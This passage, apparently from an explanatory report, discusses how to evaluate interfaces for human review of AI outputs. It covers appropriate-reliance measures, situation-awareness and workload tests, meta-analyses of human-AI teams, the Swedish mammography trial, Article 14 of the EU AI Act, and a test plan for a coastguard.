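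The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. All of them added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, to avoid prompting people to regrade everything. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Several participants wanted to see the AI's confidence so they could start with the answers where it was lowest, although this would miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

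Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into twelve points for designers to consider. Some are meant to improve the quality of the review, such as showing reviewers the effect of each correction. Others are meant to make the work bearable over time, such as giving reviewers varied cases, some choice over their order, and contact with colleagues. These goals can conflict. For example, some participants wanted a chatbot that behaved like a colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

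The workshops help explain how reviewers see their job, but nobody measured whether the paper designs would help reviewers find more errors. Removing the "accept" button is also risky, because a tired reviewer could press "finish" after reading almost nothing. The platform would need to record which items reviewers had opened, and show everyone who relies on the results that the unopened items had no human review.

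## How can one tell whether an interface improves decisions?

The participants in the grading workshops designed plausible screens for reviewing an AI's work. To find out whether such a screen helps, evaluators have to compare the decisions users make with and without it, and know which decisions were right. Asking users whether they like the screen and trust the AI, or counting how often they accept its output, is much easier but doesn't show whether they catch more errors.

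### Trust ratings and agreement rates

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's answers to a questionnaire about trusting and relying on the AI explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they agreed with it. People who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. Perhaps people who distrust an AI look harder at the evidence. Still, a company that chose the design with the highest trust rating could easily reject the one that makes people check the evidence.

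How often people agree with the AI is a measure of behavior, but it can be just as misleading. Suppose coastguard officers judge whether the ships in 100 past cases were smuggling, then see the AI's answer and can change their own. In 58 cases, the officer and the AI agree from the start (50 times rightly and 8 times wrongly), and the officer's answer stays the same. In 30 cases, the officer is wrong and the AI is right, and the officer switches to the AI's answer in 24. In the other 12, the officer is right and the AI is wrong, but the officer keeps the right answer in only six.

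The officers were right in 80 cases out of 100, the same number as the AI would have been without them. When they were right at first and the AI contradicted them, they gave up their answer half the time. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 88 cases, which could be mistaken for success. The table compares these results with those of an imaginary redesign.

| | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
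| Wrong at first, switched to the AI's right answer | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Right at first, kept own answer when the AI was wrong | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 88% | 88% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 86% |

The agreement rate is the same for both, although officers make six more correct decisions with the redesign.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed reporting the first two rows of that table separately:

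**relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right**

**relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong**

The figures for the first design are 80 and 50 percent. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

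Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which could easily be chance. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour. Neither group did much better than guessing, and the researchers had deliberately made half of the AI's advice wrong.

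Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score hides this trade-off. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but people did not override wrong advice more often.

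These measures ignore cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, such as the eight in the example, and those may be the most dangerous. They also often rest on very few cases. If officers keep their own answer in 6 of 12, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 75 percent, so the redesign's 9 of 12 might be due to chance.

The test's most awkward weakness is that people have to give an answer before they see the AI's. This requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, so the test changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this order, whereas most decision support systems show their answer first. The order may matter a good deal. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians benefited more when they saw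 the case and the AI's output together.

To test a screen that shows the AI's answer immediately, the coastguard could have one group of officers use it and another group judge the same ships without AI. It would then compare how often each group is right when the AI is wrong and when the AI is right.

### Situation awareness and workload

Reliance measures don't show why an officer accepted a wrong flag. One possibility is that the officer never took in the radar track. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed, can test for this. Researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask questions about each level of situation awareness. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. For the flagged ship, they might ask:

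- How fast is the radar contact moving?
- Could the hull in the image be that contact?
- When will the ship reach territorial waters?

Freezing the screens and asking operators what is happening can reveal failures that inspecting the display would miss. The air defence officer on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on his console, but if someone had frozen the screens and asked him what the aircraft was doing, he would probably have said that it was descending.

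SAGAT mostly tests memory, which is a problem for layered displays. An officer who can find the owner's name in two seconds has no reason to memorise it, and would score lower for using the display well. SAGAT also interrupts the work by freezing it, and it needs a simulator in which the truth is known. Another method leaves the screens on and measures how quickly people answer, but the questions may direct their attention to things they had overlooked. And awareness does not guarantee a good decision, since an officer can answer every question correctly and still send the boat to the wrong ship.

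Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they worked, and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, they also compare these six scales in pairs to show which mattered most, which determines how much each rating counts toward the overall score. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

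An average workload score can hide differences in how people work. An officer who rates mental demand at 80 and time pressure at 40 gets the same score as one who rates them at 40 and 80, but the first may be checking evidence carefully while the second is rushing. A low score isn't necessarily good, because accepting every flag takes very little work. Workload scores are therefore informative only alongside a measure of errors.

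Who takes part in a study also affects its result. Gong (2026) combined studies of workload in health care and found that using software to draft consultation notes was associated with less mental workload and burnout. But the few such studies used volunteers who had adopted the software early. People who choose a tool probably find it less tiring than colleagues who have to use it.

### People alone, AI alone, or both?

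People can do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore reviews experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons.

Hedges' g measures a difference as roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If accuracy typically varies by ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of five points. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

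The exceptions matter as much as the average:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The same interface can appear to help or harm decisions depending on who tests it and on what task. In one set of experiments, people judging fake hotel reviews alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the same interface was used for pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

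Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in that analysis. Interfaces may still matter, because the results varied widely between experiments and most of these designs gave people a complete answer to accept or reject. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone.

The pattern has held up with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second result. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. So was dividing the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks. These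 associations could reflect other differences between the experiments, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the average might be too pessimistic. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case, and the typical experiment was a single session with 30 cases. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did somewhat better (g = 0.30), but that estimate is uncertain and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. It is plausible that feedback helps, since people can hardly learn to spot misleading explanations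 if they never find out which ones misled them, but the coastguard gets such feedback only for inspected ships.

Averages can also hide harm in single cases. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that none of its 667 users could clearly expect to do worse with AI than without it. But the AI turned some right answers into wrong ones, and gains on other questions made up for them. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but a patient whose doctor abandons a correct diagnosis doesn't benefit from another patient's gain.

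In medicine, Liu and colleagues found much the same split as in the larger analyses. AI helps clinicians, but the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, while factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36 percent. An evaluation that measured only quality would have missed the errors.

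Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, copying the AI isn't an option, so Vaccaro and colleagues accept people working alone as a useful comparison. A designer choosing between two screens also needs to compare them directly, which the meta-analyses don't do.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Laboratory experiments usually end when the participant gives an answer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists, then followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

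In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 10 went on a worklist for two readers, and the rest went on a worklist for one. Radiologists could see the score in the worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

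| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a reprinted press release from The Lancet, gives the counts. In the trial's first 80,033 women, AI also reduced the number of readings by 44.3 percent.

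Sensitivity rose significantly, false alarms did not, and radiologists had much less to read. These are strong results, given that incorrect suggestions badly misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence that women were better off is weaker. The press release reports a 12 percent reduction in cancers that appeared between screenings, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore shows that AI was acceptably close to standard reading on this measure, but not that it was better. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding 76 more cancers at screening, rather than from the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Following the women for longer should help settle this.

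The trial also cannot show which part of the interface helped, because the score, the two worklists, the marks, the delay before the marks and the recall instruction were all introduced together. Staffing changed too, because only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read from the single-reader list. Perhaps the software's ranking produced most of the benefit and the marks had no effect, or the marks helped and the visible score did harm. A hospital that bought the same software but showed the marks without the delay would be using a design this trial did not test. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would have to show them for a random half of the examinations and keep everything else the same.

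### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act will soon require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These include many systems for hiring, education and border control. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European equivalent of Maven.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Work continues on the technical standards that should turn the law into concrete procedures.

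Article 14 lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not prescribe a test. The last two columns below suggest evidence a company could offer.

| What overseers must be able to do | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | A manual lists error rates | Operators can predict which cases it gets wrong |
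| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning appears at login | Operators reject wrong outputs late in a shift as well as early |
| Interpret the output correctly | A pop-up defines the score | Operators choose sensible actions at different scores |
| Disregard or reverse an output | The screen has an override button | Operators override wrong outputs in time and keep right ones |
| Stop the system | The screen has a stop button | Operators stop it in a drill and carry on without it |

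The second row is the hardest to enforce, because people can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects design and context as causes of the bias. This gap is serious because a provider might show that officers catch most errors when they have five minutes per ship, and an agency might then give them only 90 seconds. The provider should therefore state the working conditions under which its evidence holds, and the agency should repeat the test if its own conditions are harsher.

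### A test plan for the coastguard

Suppose the coastguard wants to know whether the three-layer record is better than its present screen. It could replay past watches in a simulator, using ships whose activities are now known, and add errors to them. The errors should resemble mistakes the platform has made, such as a hull matched to the wrong ship or an owner's name that is years out of date. Extreme errors would be easy to catch on any screen, so they wouldn't show which is better. Some watches should also include a smuggler the software failed to flag.

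The share of wrong flags in a test should be close to the real share. If officers meet an error in every third record, they will be far more suspicious than on a normal night. But a realistic test takes a long time. When five flags in 100 are wrong, an officer has to see 200 flags to meet ten errors, which takes six or seven watches at 31 flags a night.

A reliable comparison needs many errors. If officers catch 50 percent of errors on one screen and 70 percent on another, the coastguard would need about 93 errors per screen to detect the difference, even if every answer were independent. Answers from the same officer tend to be similar, so ten officers with ten errors each would probably be too few. Several stations could share the test, and each officer could use both screens on different nights, in random order.

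The participants should be working officers, whereas 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The officers should work under realistic pressure, with 300 ships on the chart, radio calls to answer and a real deadline for sending the boat. Some errors should come near the end of the watch, when people are tired. A few officers should continue for several weeks and learn how their cases turned out, because a screen that seems confusing on the first night may work well by the twentieth.

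Before the test, the coastguard should write down what would count as an improvement. Officers who catch more wrong flags may still do worse overall if they also miss more smugglers. Using the earlier figures, three fewer wasted trips save 720 minutes, but missing two more smugglers loses 1,200. The main result should therefore combine both kinds of mistake with the time officers spend checking. Questionnaires can help explain the result, but shouldn't be used to decide whether the screen is better. The coastguard should also score officers working without the AI and the AI working alone on the same ships. If the new screen improves decisions, the coastguard can remove one feature at a time in further tests to see which ones matter.

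No simulation can cover everything that happens after release. In the press release that ecancer reprinted, Lång recommends continuous monitoring when health services introduce AI, because its effects may differ between places and change over time. The coastguard could keep comparing flags with inspection results and randomly checking hidden ships.

The coastguard could also keep seeding errors during real watches. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A false label on a real ship is riskier, so the platform must reveal the test before any order leaves the station. Suppose officers normally catch 80 percent of 20 seeded errors a month. If their performance hasn't changed, they will catch 11 or fewer in only about one month in 100. After such a month, the coastguard should look for a cause,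 starting with recent changes to the software or to the number of ships each officer has to watch.
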